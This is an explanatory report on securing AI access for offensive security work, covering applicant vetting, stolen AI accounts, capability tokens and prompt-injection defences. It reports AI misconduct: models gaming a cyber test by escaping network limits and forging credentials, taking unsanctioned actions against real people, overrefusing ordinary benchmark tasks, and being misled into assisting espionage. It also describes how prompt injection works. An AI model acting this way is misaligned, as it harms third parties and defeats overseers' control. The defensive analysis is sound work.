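| Hardware key | Whoever signs in holds the device that the user registered | All five claims about the user |

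Anthropic requires individuals to show a physical government document, and may also ask for a live selfie, which makes a stolen passport less useful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group that used automation to get through identity checks at exchanges and marketplaces. The group also lured people to fake verification pages and captured their sessions once they had proved their identities. AI access programmes rely on similar checks, although these attacks did not target them.

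A registration number shows that a company exists, and almost anyone can register a company. Other evidence has to link the applicant to the company. Anthropic accepts an organization's application only from an owner or administrator of its account, and wants them to use an email address at the organization's domain if it has one.

To verify skill, Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. But a criminal can also have good evidence of skill. One extortionist in Anthropic's threat report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted.

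Checks on authorization are weaker. When an in-house team confirms to Anthropic that someone approves its tests in advance, it is only promising to follow a procedure. Anthropic's instructions don't require the team to show the approvals. OpenAI likewise tells Daybreak members to test only authorized targets.

A developer could ask for better proof by requiring the tester's client to place a code on the server before the assistant attacks it. Anthropic uses a similar check when a customer links an Amazon or Google cloud account to its programme: the customer must run a command to show that they administer the account. Requiring a code would help with requests to attack a live server, but much less with requests for an exploit alone, because the finished exploit works on any server with the same flaw.

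A hardware key holds a secret that never leaves the device. The key uses the secret to answer a challenge from the website, so the website can confirm that the same device is present each time. OpenAI checks signed information from each new key to confirm the key's model, and doesn't count a passkey (a stored sign-in credential) saved on a phone or in a password manager as a hardware key. This is good evidence that the registered device is present, but if OpenAI approved the wrong person to begin with, the key will keep letting that person in.

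None of these checks can establish intent, and even an honest answer from the applicant might not settle it. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its biology cases meant harm. It also cites the Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. One of them could have passed every check in the table and sincerely said that they meant well.

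### Spies who said they were testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organizations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators said they worked for cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. They also split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

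The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

The operators gave Claude a false account of their employer, authorization and intent, and Claude could not check any of it. In the study of student defenders described earlier, by contrast, models refused more often when users said they had authorization. The study tested different models, but the two cases suggest that a model can err either by believing a false claim of authorization or by becoming more likely to refuse a legitimate user who makes one.

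Anthropic's 2026 rules would have made the deception harder. To get Red Team Access by impersonating a known security firm, the spies would have needed control of an account at that firm or a convincing imitation of one. To qualify through a small front company, they would have had to build the staff and track record that Anthropic asks of small testing firms. A determined government could do all of this, but an ordinary criminal probably couldn't, or would find it easier to steal someone else's account.

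The group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organizations.

### How many malicious users get through?

Checks can be imperfect and still be good enough. In the running example, 1 asker in 1,000 is malicious, and helping is worthwhile only if the share is below about 1 in 10,000. Let p be the malicious share of applicants, g the fraction of legitimate applicants whom the developer approves, and m the fraction of malicious applicants who get in. The malicious share of approved users is then

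pm / (pm + (1 − p)g)

Suppose 1,000 of a million applicants are malicious. If the checks pass 90% of the legitimate applicants and 2% of the malicious ones, the developer approves 899,100 legitimate applicants and 20 malicious ones. About 1 approved user in 45,000 is then malicious, which is well below the threshold.

Suppose that half of the malicious applicants get in, because those who fail the checks can buy or steal an approved account. The approved group then includes 500 malicious users, or about 1 in 1,800, which is more than five times the threshold. The developer would do better to refuse the whole group, even though it has kept out half of the malicious applicants and approved most of the honest ones.

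| Malicious applicants who get in | Malicious share of approved users | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 45,000 | Yes |
| 9% | 1 in 10,000 | Borderline |
| 50% | 1 in 1,800 | No |

Repeated attempts could push a malicious applicant's chance of getting in above the 9% limit. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a malicious applicant who tried six times would have about an 11% chance of succeeding, which would be too high even if every honest applicant eventually passed. Real attempts aren't independent, because Anthropic can compare a new application with the old one. Many criminals would also lose patience and stop applying.

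Thieves would need to take over only a small share of accounts to reach the number of malicious users the developer can tolerate. With about 900,000 approved users, that number is roughly 90. In the 2% case, 20 malicious users have already passed the checks, so about 70 stolen accounts, or 1 in 13,000, would be enough.

Applicants may also differ from the people who send requests today. Criminals have more to gain from relaxed safeguards than hobbyists do, so they might be more common among applicants. If 1 applicant in 100 were malicious, the checks that pass 2% of malicious applicants would leave about 1 malicious user in 4,500, which is too many. But requiring a passport may deter most criminals from applying. All of these figures are illustrations, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's programme documents don't give the real pass rates or the malicious share.

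### The Mythos Preview leak

Anthropic announced the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum reportedly gained access to the model the same day. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a forum member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), they then guessed where to find the model using information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training startup.

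Most of this comes from Bloomberg, which relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so the basic claim of access is fairly solid. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web adds that the company had no evidence the access extended further. The group's source also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models, which is much less certain.

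The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites (The Decoder). Anthropic may have been lucky that hobbyists gained access before criminals did. The group had reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so neither monitoring nor revocation had yet stopped it.

The contractor was presumably a real person with a real employer, so checking identity and employment wouldn't have helped. The outcome depended on how much that person's login could reach and who else was using it. If Anthropic had never assigned Mythos to the contractor but the login could reach it anyway, that is a case of ambient authority.

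Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes David Lindner, a security executive, who thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. If, for example, 3,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing it with an outsider, the chance that at least one will is about 95%. For a team of 75, Anthropic's current limit for Red Team Access, the chance is about 7%.

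Lindner went further and concluded that if a random forum had Mythos, China must already have it too. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, although a government would have had more reason to try to get it.

### The trade in AI accounts

Criminals also sell access to AI accounts in bulk. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes an investigation by Okta, which sells identity products and so benefits from concern about stolen accounts. In one collection of stolen data, released on August 2, 2026, Okta found records from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. The records included thousands of session tokens that still worked for technology and AI services, and dozens of valid API keys.

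A session token is a string that a website gives the browser after login so the user doesn't have to type a password on every page. Someone who copies the token can often use the account without signing in. This gets around multi-factor sign-in because the real user has already completed it. Kirk reports that one software architect received a bill for $25,000 of AI use he hadn't authorized, and that another organization's bill reached nearly $1 million.

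Other sellers open new accounts instead of stealing old ones. Okta examined a service called Poison Claude, which said it pooled accounts with free cloud credits and charged customers 5 to 15% of the official price. An error by its operators revealed 872 active users. Anthropic also describes a group that advertised discounted Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details.

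Okta's reports on this trade concern general AI accounts, so they don't show that criminals are buying access to the higher tiers. Someone who buys an ordinary Claude account still gets the usual refusals. But the same malware would work on a penetration tester's laptop, and an account that can be used to write exploits should be worth more to a criminal than one that can't.

Criminals have used stolen AI access for attacks. According to Anthropic, one activist ran a month-long campaign against European political groups entirely on stolen API keys. Extortionists linked to the ShinyHunters group used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The owner of a stolen key pays for the attack and may also look responsible for it. If an approved tester lost control of her key, Anthropic's records would at first show a vetted professional doing the sort of work she was approved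 to do.

### OpenAI's verification error

OpenAI's own checks went wrong in August 2026. Around August 19, users of Daybreak Blue reported that their access had disappeared without warning. OpenAI replied in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that a technical issue had affected a limited set of users, who would need to verify again. On its help page, OpenAI said it had corrected a problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts, adding, "This was our error".

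Neither statement explains what the error was. If the process had approved people who should have failed, m was higher than OpenAI thought. If it had lost the records of people who had properly passed, OpenAI was wrongly shutting out honest users, which lowered g. The help page's description fits the first explanation slightly better, but it isn't clear.

Some users said that verifying again didn't work either. One person in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) reported losing Blue after using it for more than a month. They reapplied as instructed, but the system found them ineligible, and support staff said they couldn't change the result. Another user reported that the system blocked further attempts after three failures. Nobody has confirmed these reports, and some of the users may have been ineligible.

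OpenAI's help page at the time said that it allowed no retries or appeals after a rejection. This policy kept malicious applicants from trying repeatedly, but also made mistaken rejections permanent. By late November, OpenAI sometimes offered another attempt, although its support staff still couldn't override a decision.

### Keeping an approved account in the right hands

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to the risk of theft with several security requirements, and each one leaves gaps that another has to cover.

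Phishing-resistant sign-in has the best record. Google said in 2018 that it had had no confirmed takeovers of employees' work accounts since it began requiring physical keys in early 2017. Okta says it hasn't seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. That evidence is weaker because Okta sells passkey support and fraudsters may choose services that don't require passkeys. An attacker with a stolen session token can bypass even the strongest login, so a service has to watch for tokens that suddenly appear on a different device or network.

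If the ShinyHunters victim had replaced its keys every seven days, as Anthropic requires of approved members, the attackers' key would have stopped working within a week. Short-lived keys would have done less to stop the activist, whose software searched for exposed keys and rotated between them. Malware that stays on a computer can also collect each new session as the user signs in. Anthropic recommends replacing stored keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves which system it is running on and receives a temporary credential.

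Network limits make a stolen credential useless from an unapproved address, which is why OpenAI requires a list of approved addresses for API access to GPT-6 Cyber. These limits don't stop someone who is already inside an approved network. The Mythos group reportedly got in through a vendor's environment, so network limits might not have stopped them if that environment had been approved.

Monitoring tracks what people do after they gain access. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic used automated safeguards and its own investigations to find and ban 832 accounts that broke its rules on cyber misuse. The bans show that monitoring catches some attackers, but not what share it catches or how much damage they do before they are caught.

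Monitoring also requires someone to keep and examine users' conversations, and security firms may object because their work contains clients' secrets. Anthropic makes members of its cyber programme accept data retention unless they have an exemption. It has reason to require this because one platform in its biology cases, which served virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, hid their requests by sending them through a service that kept no data. As a possible compromise, Anthropic has announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine zero data retention with automated monitoring (Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Eligible organizations will be able to store the data in cloud systems they control.

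A developer that finds misuse can revoke access. OpenAI also withdraws an individual's approval if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a suitable hardware key registered. They must then verify their identity again. Revocation may not keep a determined user out for long. After Anthropic banned the virologists' platform in May 2026, its operator returned within days and was soon using new subscriptions under new identities.

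Verification could make bans last longer. A criminal can replace an ordinary account with a new email address and payment card, but a testing firm can't quickly replace its accreditation, history and record of client work. Approved users therefore have more to lose, which may be the best argument for checking identities even though an identity proves nothing about intent.

### Has an approved user abused their access?

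There seems to be no public case of a vetted member of the cyber programmes using relaxed safeguards to attack someone. The contractor in the Mythos incident comes closest, but that person was outside the later tier system, and the group reportedly did nothing harmful with the model.

The cyber misuse in Anthropic's threat report didn't involve Fable or Mythos. The report also describes a criminal group that attacked about 30 AI companies in four days while trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. The group tried more than a dozen ways to reach it, and all of them failed. These results are encouraging, but they don't show which protection was responsible, because Fable has strong safeguards of its own and few people had access to Mythos.

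Anthropic did find misuse of its Opus and Sonnet models, and it had already been offering some of these with reduced safeguards to vetted users. It didn't report whether any of the banned accounts had that approval. The cases in its report run only to August 2026, before Anthropic introduced its three tiers. Developers could help by publishing how many approved accounts they have suspended, and how many of those had been stolen.

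## Can capability tokens limit what an AI agent does?

Developers let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, test their models with some safeguards off, and it would pass almost any check on who is asking. In July 2026 it gave several models a security puzzle on a simulated network, with internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

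Nobody had told the model either to do this or not to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. The model's own judgement was a poor safeguard. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and the model often attacked even in cases where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

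In the same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on July 21 and added details a week later. On August 26 it published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation. An internal research model with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible. OpenAI hadn't given the models internet access, but they could use an internal service for installing software that did have access, and they found ways to make it send requests for them. OpenAI says its monitoring of models' reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

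Capability tokens limit what an agent can reach no matter who is using it, so they might prevent this kind of failure, which vetting the user can't.

### Tickets instead of names

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. Computers had begun to run several people's programs at once, and the programs had to share some data without damaging the rest. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, each running program has a list of capabilities, which the operating system keeps where the program can't alter it. Each entry points to one object, such as a block of memory, and records what the program may do with it. The program refers to "entry 3" instead of naming an object, so it can't refer to anything that isn't on its list. A program can also start another program and grant it some of these entries.

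Norm Hardy described what can go wrong without such lists in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy had worked at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics on its own use in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing file. A customer named that file for the debugging output. The customer had no right to change it, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights, so the compiler overwrote the billing data.

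The compiler ran with authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and it couldn't indicate which authority it was using for each file. A programmer could have added a check for the billing file's name, but would also have had to think of every other file that needed protection. With capabilities, the customer would have passed the compiler the right to write to a file along with the file's name. A customer without that right to the billing file couldn't have passed it on.

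An AI agent that obeys a planted instruction in an email is a confused deputy too. The attacker has no access to the user's mailbox, but the agent does, and the mail server checks only the agent's login. OpenAI's software service was in a similar position when it sent requests on behalf of models that had no internet access. In each case the deputy had ambient authority, which it could use for anyone who managed to direct it.

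Capabilities would have solved Tymshare's problem more neatly than they solve the agent's. An agent usually has its tokens before it reads the attacker's email, and it may then use them as the attacker wishes. Either the tokens have to be narrow enough that misuse does little damage, or another part of the system has to check where each instruction came from.

An operator can confine a program in a capability system by starting it without any capability that leads outside, because a program can pass a capability only to a program that it already has a capability to contact. Mark Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro made this argument in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003). They were answering critics who had long doubted that capabilities could control who ends up with access, partly because anyone who holds a capability can pass it on. They also pointed out that access-control lists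 don't prevent sharing either, since a person on the list can always fetch the file for a friend.

Critics also complained that a capability token could not be taken back once it was given out. Miller and colleagues pointed to an old solution, in which the owner hands out a token for a small go-between program rather than for the file itself. The program forwards requests to the file until the owner switches it off, which also cuts off anyone who got the token second-hand.

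The confinement argument applies to capabilities that an operating system keeps in protected memory. The tokens that AI agents use across the internet are usually strings of characters, which an agent can paste into an email. Miller and colleagues treated copyable keys as a separate model with weaker properties. Designers can compensate by tying a token to one agent, keeping it out of the text the model reads, or making it expire within seconds.

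### A token for cleaning up old branches

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to delete old branches from the repository for her company's web shop. A repository holds a project's code, and a branch is a separate line of work for trying out a change. Teams tend to leave dozens of finished branches in place. If the agent uses the programmer's own login, it can delete branches in every repository she works on, change the shop's code, and perhaps invite new users.

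A user could give an AI agent a macaroon, a token whose permissions the holder can narrow without asking the server that issued it. Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons in 2014. They rely on a keyed hash called HMAC, which combines a secret key with a piece of text to produce a short code. Anyone who knows the key can recompute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key.

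Let K be the repository server's secret key. The server starts the chain with an identifier for the programmer's access:

s₀ = HMAC(K, "access 481")

Her software then adds two limits. Each time, it uses the previous code as the key:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "repository = webshop")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "time before 17:00")

The agent receives the three pieces of text and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. When it asks to delete a branch, the server starts from K, repeats the calculation with the text on the token, and compares the result with s₂. It also checks that every limit holds, so it will refuse the same request at 17:05.

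Now suppose a planted instruction leads the agent to try to remove the time limit. The shortened token would need the code s₁, which the agent can't calculate from s₂. The agent can easily add a limit, however, because s₂ is the key for the next step. If it gives part of the job to a helper that only needs to see the list of branches, it can calculate s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "action = list branches") and hand over the narrower token without contacting the server.

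The programmer's software has to add the first limits before the agent sees the token, because anyone who holds s₀ has all of her rights. She would probably want more than two limits, and each leaves some actions unrestricted.

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repository = webshop | Damage to other projects | Any change to the web shop's repository |
| Time before 17:00 | Use of a stolen token tomorrow | Rapid damage this afternoon |
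| Action = list or delete branches | Altering code, inviting users | Deletion of unfinished work |
| Branch already merged | Loss of changes the team hasn't yet adopted | Deletion of a merged branch that somebody still uses |

A limit works only if the server can check it. The server can check whether the team has merged a branch into the main code, but it can't check whether a branch is "old" until someone defines the term. It should also reject any token that carries a limit it doesn't recognize, or a misspelled limit would be ignored without warning. A rule such as "at most 20 deletions" requires the server to keep count, because the token is the same each time the agent uses it.

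### Capabilities in ordinary software

The best evidence that software can enforce such limits exactly comes from seL4, a small operating system kernel that controls access through capabilities. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. Later proofs showed that the kernel stops programs from changing or reading each other's data without permission, provided whoever sets up the system assigns the capabilities correctly. The original proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools, and assumed that the hardware works as expected.

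Few organizations will replace their operating system to get capabilities, so Robert Watson and colleagues added them to an existing one, FreeBSD, in a 2010 project called Capsicum. A program using Capsicum first opens the files and connections it needs, then enters a mode in which it can't open anything else by name. Sandboxing the Chromium browser this way took about 100 lines of code, compared with more than 22,000 for its Windows sandbox.

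Other programs needed more work. In tcpdump, which displays network traffic, the new mode at first broke the lookup of computer names, which relied on files that the program could no longer open. The compression program gzip needed around 400 lines of changes. FreeBSD adopted Capsicum, but Google's Linux version never became part of the standard kernel.

CHERI, from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, builds capabilities into the processor. Ordinary programs find data with pointers, which are numbers that give a location in memory, and many attacks work by making a program follow a wrong one. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities that also set the range of memory the program may access and what it may do there, and the processor rejects any that software has tampered with. In 2020 Microsoft's security researchers estimated that CHERI, combined with some other measures,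 would have stopped at least two-thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019.

In a 2021 study, Watson, Ben Laurie and Alex Richardson adapted about six million lines of desktop software to CHERI and changed only about 1 line in 4,000. But CHERI needs new chips, so a company can't simply install it on its existing computers.

In all three projects, the main difficulty was older software written on the assumption that it could access anything. AI agents are easier to restrict in one respect, because their tool calls usually pass through a runtime that can check each one, but nobody knows in advance which calls they will make, and that makes limits harder to set.

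### Keeping planted instructions out of the plan

Much of the research on capabilities for AI agents is about prompt injection. A common test is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack software. It plants an attacker's instructions in the emails, files and messages that the agent reads, and researchers count how often the attacker succeeds. They also count how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, because taking away all its tools would stop the attacks but also prevent it from doing the tasks.

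CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses two language models. One writes a short program for the task from the user's request, without seeing the emails or web pages involved. The other reads those emails and pages but has no tools, and can only return information such as an address. Ordinary software then runs the program. An instruction planted in an email can therefore change the address but can't add a step to the program.

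A changed address can cause harm by itself, so CaMeL also tags each value with its source and who may read it. A policy checks these tags before each tool call. CaMeL's designers call the tags capabilities, although the tags describe data rather than give a program the right to use something. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a security policy can block a legitimate task. An agent looks up Bob's address in a chat channel and sends him a message. One of the paper's sample policies forbids direct messages to recipients from untrusted sources. This would stop an attack in which someone posts a false address for Bob, but it would also block the legitimate message, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel.

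CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when the agent reached that step, perhaps after a lot of work. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a model of every path it could take and searches for one that breaks the rule. It passes any such path to the language model, which can then repair the plan. Because CaMeLoT assumes a loop can run any number of times, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

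*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that tracks what an agent has read. FIDES stores untrusted text in variables that the agent can pass to a tool without reading. If the agent reads the text, FIDES marks the whole context as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as payments. With these policies on, none of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against an unprotected agent. The next table shows how many ordinary tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o without attacks.

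| Environment | Unprotected agent | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that figure compares the last two columns. Compared with the unprotected agent, the average fell from 84% to 50%. Many of the failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how a prompt injection works. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, the travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

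The perfect security score also depended on unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company setting up its own agent can't label fields this way because it doesn't know in advance which attacks it will face.

### Permission for each call

A simpler approach leaves the agent's design alone and checks each tool call against a set of rules. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent messages to Slack, so the model proposes new rules that let the agent read mail and post to Slack.

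Ordinary software compares the old rules with the new ones. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any added permission needs approval. If one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model may propose a rule that allows it, but the software will detect the extra permission and hold it for approval.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as without Progent. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every extra permission automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and each addition, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the changes needed approval.

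Progent seems to have a much better balance than FIDES but gives a weaker guarantee. On ASB, most of the remaining attacks used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools, so the language model wrote rules that let them through. FIDES doesn't depend on a model to identify what is suspicious, as long as someone has labelled the data correctly.

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) comes closer to the classic idea of a ticket. When the agent proposes a tool call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a token for it, and a separate gateway checks the token before the tool runs. In a sample policy for a bank, each payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the agent must already have permission to check the balance. The recipient also has to appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request, and not only in a transaction record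 that an attacker could have written.

With GPT-5.4, AgentCap stopped every attack in the AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks, though Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once. AgentCap also allowed every legitimate operation in scenarios they built themselves, but this is an easier test than completing the benchmarks' tasks.

AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, 0.8 by default. Each anomaly, including a refused request, multiplies the score by 0.7. Three in a row lower it from 0.8 to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27, at which point the agent loses all its permissions. Each normal call raises the score by only 1% of its distance from 1. By these formulas, an agent that falls to 0.56 needs 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8, the score that the sample policy requires for a payment. Such a slow recovery may be wise if somebody is attacking the agent, but it would also stop an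 agent that had only made a mistake from making payments for quite a while.

### When agents hand work to other agents

A defence that works for each agent separately can fail when the agents exchange messages. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarising some job applicants. One agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

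Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data from tools, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read. Averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the two channels. The researchers set no policies on the data itself, so the test measured only how well the system kept untrusted text out of the plan.

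On a separate set of professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the rate fell by 13.4 points. The second channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. If this pattern continues, the defence will become more practical as models improve.

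Better models may also need CaMeL less. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without it. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding much from this, because attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model in a large test. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even without an attack, possibly because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection.

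A service that receives a request from an agent also needs to know on whose authority the agent is acting. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed a system of authenticated delegation, summarized in *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026). One token identifies the user, and another describes the agent and its limits. The user signs a third token that links the two and states what the agent may do and until when. This leaves a clear record of who asked for what, but every further handover of authority requires a new token from a central server. Veski and colleagues instead use macaroons, tokens whose permissions agents can narrow themselves, and found that each handover was about 30 times faster than with a standard method.

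*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a program that checks agents' tokens before every tool call. The program blocked four attacks that had all succeeded in the default setup: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra privileges, and a helper agent under an attacker's control. This is a small test, but the program has only about 160 lines, so basic checks evidently don't require much code.

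### What a valid token still allows

Someone has to write the policy that this software enforces, and that policy can contain errors. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran an automatic check on their own bank policy and found a permission that no agent could obtain because of conflicting rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand.

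Software can propose the permissions instead. CAPMAS compares the user's request with descriptions of everything the user is allowed to do, and picks the closest matches before any agent starts work. It found all the necessary permissions for about 90% of requests, and granted 99.5% fewer unnecessary ones than a system that gives agents all of the user's rights. For the rest of the requests, the agent would presumably be unable to finish the task.

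When a program gets stuck, people tend to give it broader permissions. Linux had this problem after its developers divided root's power into separate pieces. They attached so many new features to one piece, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, that it can plausibly be called "the new root", according to the Linux manual. An agent's token could become too powerful in the same way if its owner adds a broad rule every time a task fails.

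An agent can also do harm with permissions it needs. The branch token lets the agent delete a merged branch that a colleague still uses. Permissions that are harmless separately, such as reading private files and sending messages to outsiders, can be dangerous together. AgentCap lets an administrator forbid such combinations, but some tasks require both permissions. Progent doesn't address attacks that change only what the agent tells its user, so an agent that can only read email could still report that a fraudulent invoice is genuine.

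AISI's agents had far more access than they needed. They were supposed to use the internet to download tools, and a token limited to downloads from approved sites wouldn't have let them open accounts or contact strangers. AISI says it is building finer network controls for these tests. But if the task had been to contribute to an open-source project, the agent would have needed permission to propose changes. A token that permits useful changes also permits malicious ones, so the maintainer had to tell them apart.

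The software that checks the tokens can also fail. OpenAI had restricted its models' network access before the Hugging Face incident, but the models got around the restriction through unknown flaws in a service they were allowed to use. OpenAI reports that they also obtained a key that the service used to sign credentials, and forged an administrator's credentials. An agent that obtained K could forge macaroons in the same way. AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is the right standard, but it requires the enforcing software to withstand an attacker as skilled as the newest models, and very little software has a proof like seL4's.

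Tokens are even less effective at limiting dangerous knowledge. If the penetration tester's token for a permissive model expires at 17:00, she can no longer ask it for exploits, but she still has the one it gave her at 16:30.

### Permission from the target's owner

A different token might help with the tester's contract, which OpenAI and Anthropic mostly take on trust. The client could issue a signed token that names the server, her firm, the permitted kinds of test and the end date. If her agent ran on the developer's computers, a gateway could check the token before each connection and block any server the token doesn't name.

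The developer would need to know that the token came from the server's owner. Companies that issue website certificates solve a similar problem by asking the applicant to put a code on the site or in its domain's public records. The client could publish a signing key in the same place. Macaroons would suit this arrangement because they can carry a condition that only a third party can satisfy, so the tester's token for the permissive model could be valid only together with a client's permission.

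For an honest tester, this would catch a mistyped address before the agent attacked a stranger's system. It would also stop an agent from going into another company's systems to look for an answer, as long as the agent couldn't break the gateway.

The code offers less protection against an intruder who has already broken into a web server, because he can put it there himself and ask for help "testing" the rest of the company's network. Requiring the code in the domain's records would make this harder, since an intruder on the web server usually can't edit them. Ownership can also be divided. A shop may control its website but rent the server from a cloud company, which has its own rules about attack tests.

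A client's token wouldn't stop a thief who only wants an exploit, since he could approve a test of his own server and then use the exploit elsewhere. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep the exploit on its own computers and tell the user only whether the attack worked, much as Anthropic keeps Mythos behind its code-scanning product. But then a real tester couldn't give the exploit to her client, who may want it to check that the repair works.

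## Do people read confirmation prompts?

Token systems for AI agents still leave some decisions to a person, such as whether to approve the extra permissions that Progent holds back. Researchers have studied how carefully people make similar decisions in Windows, in web browsers and on Android phones.

### Why people click "Allow"

Habituation is the decline in attention to a repeated signal. According to Vance, Jenkins and colleagues in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), the brain forms a model of a signal the first time a person sees it and compares later signals with that model. If they match, the person relies on the model and looks less closely. This happens automatically and is usually helpful because it saves attention for new things.

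A user who dismisses a warning out of habit may still understand it. Other users dismiss a warning because they don't understand it, and looking at it longer wouldn't help them.

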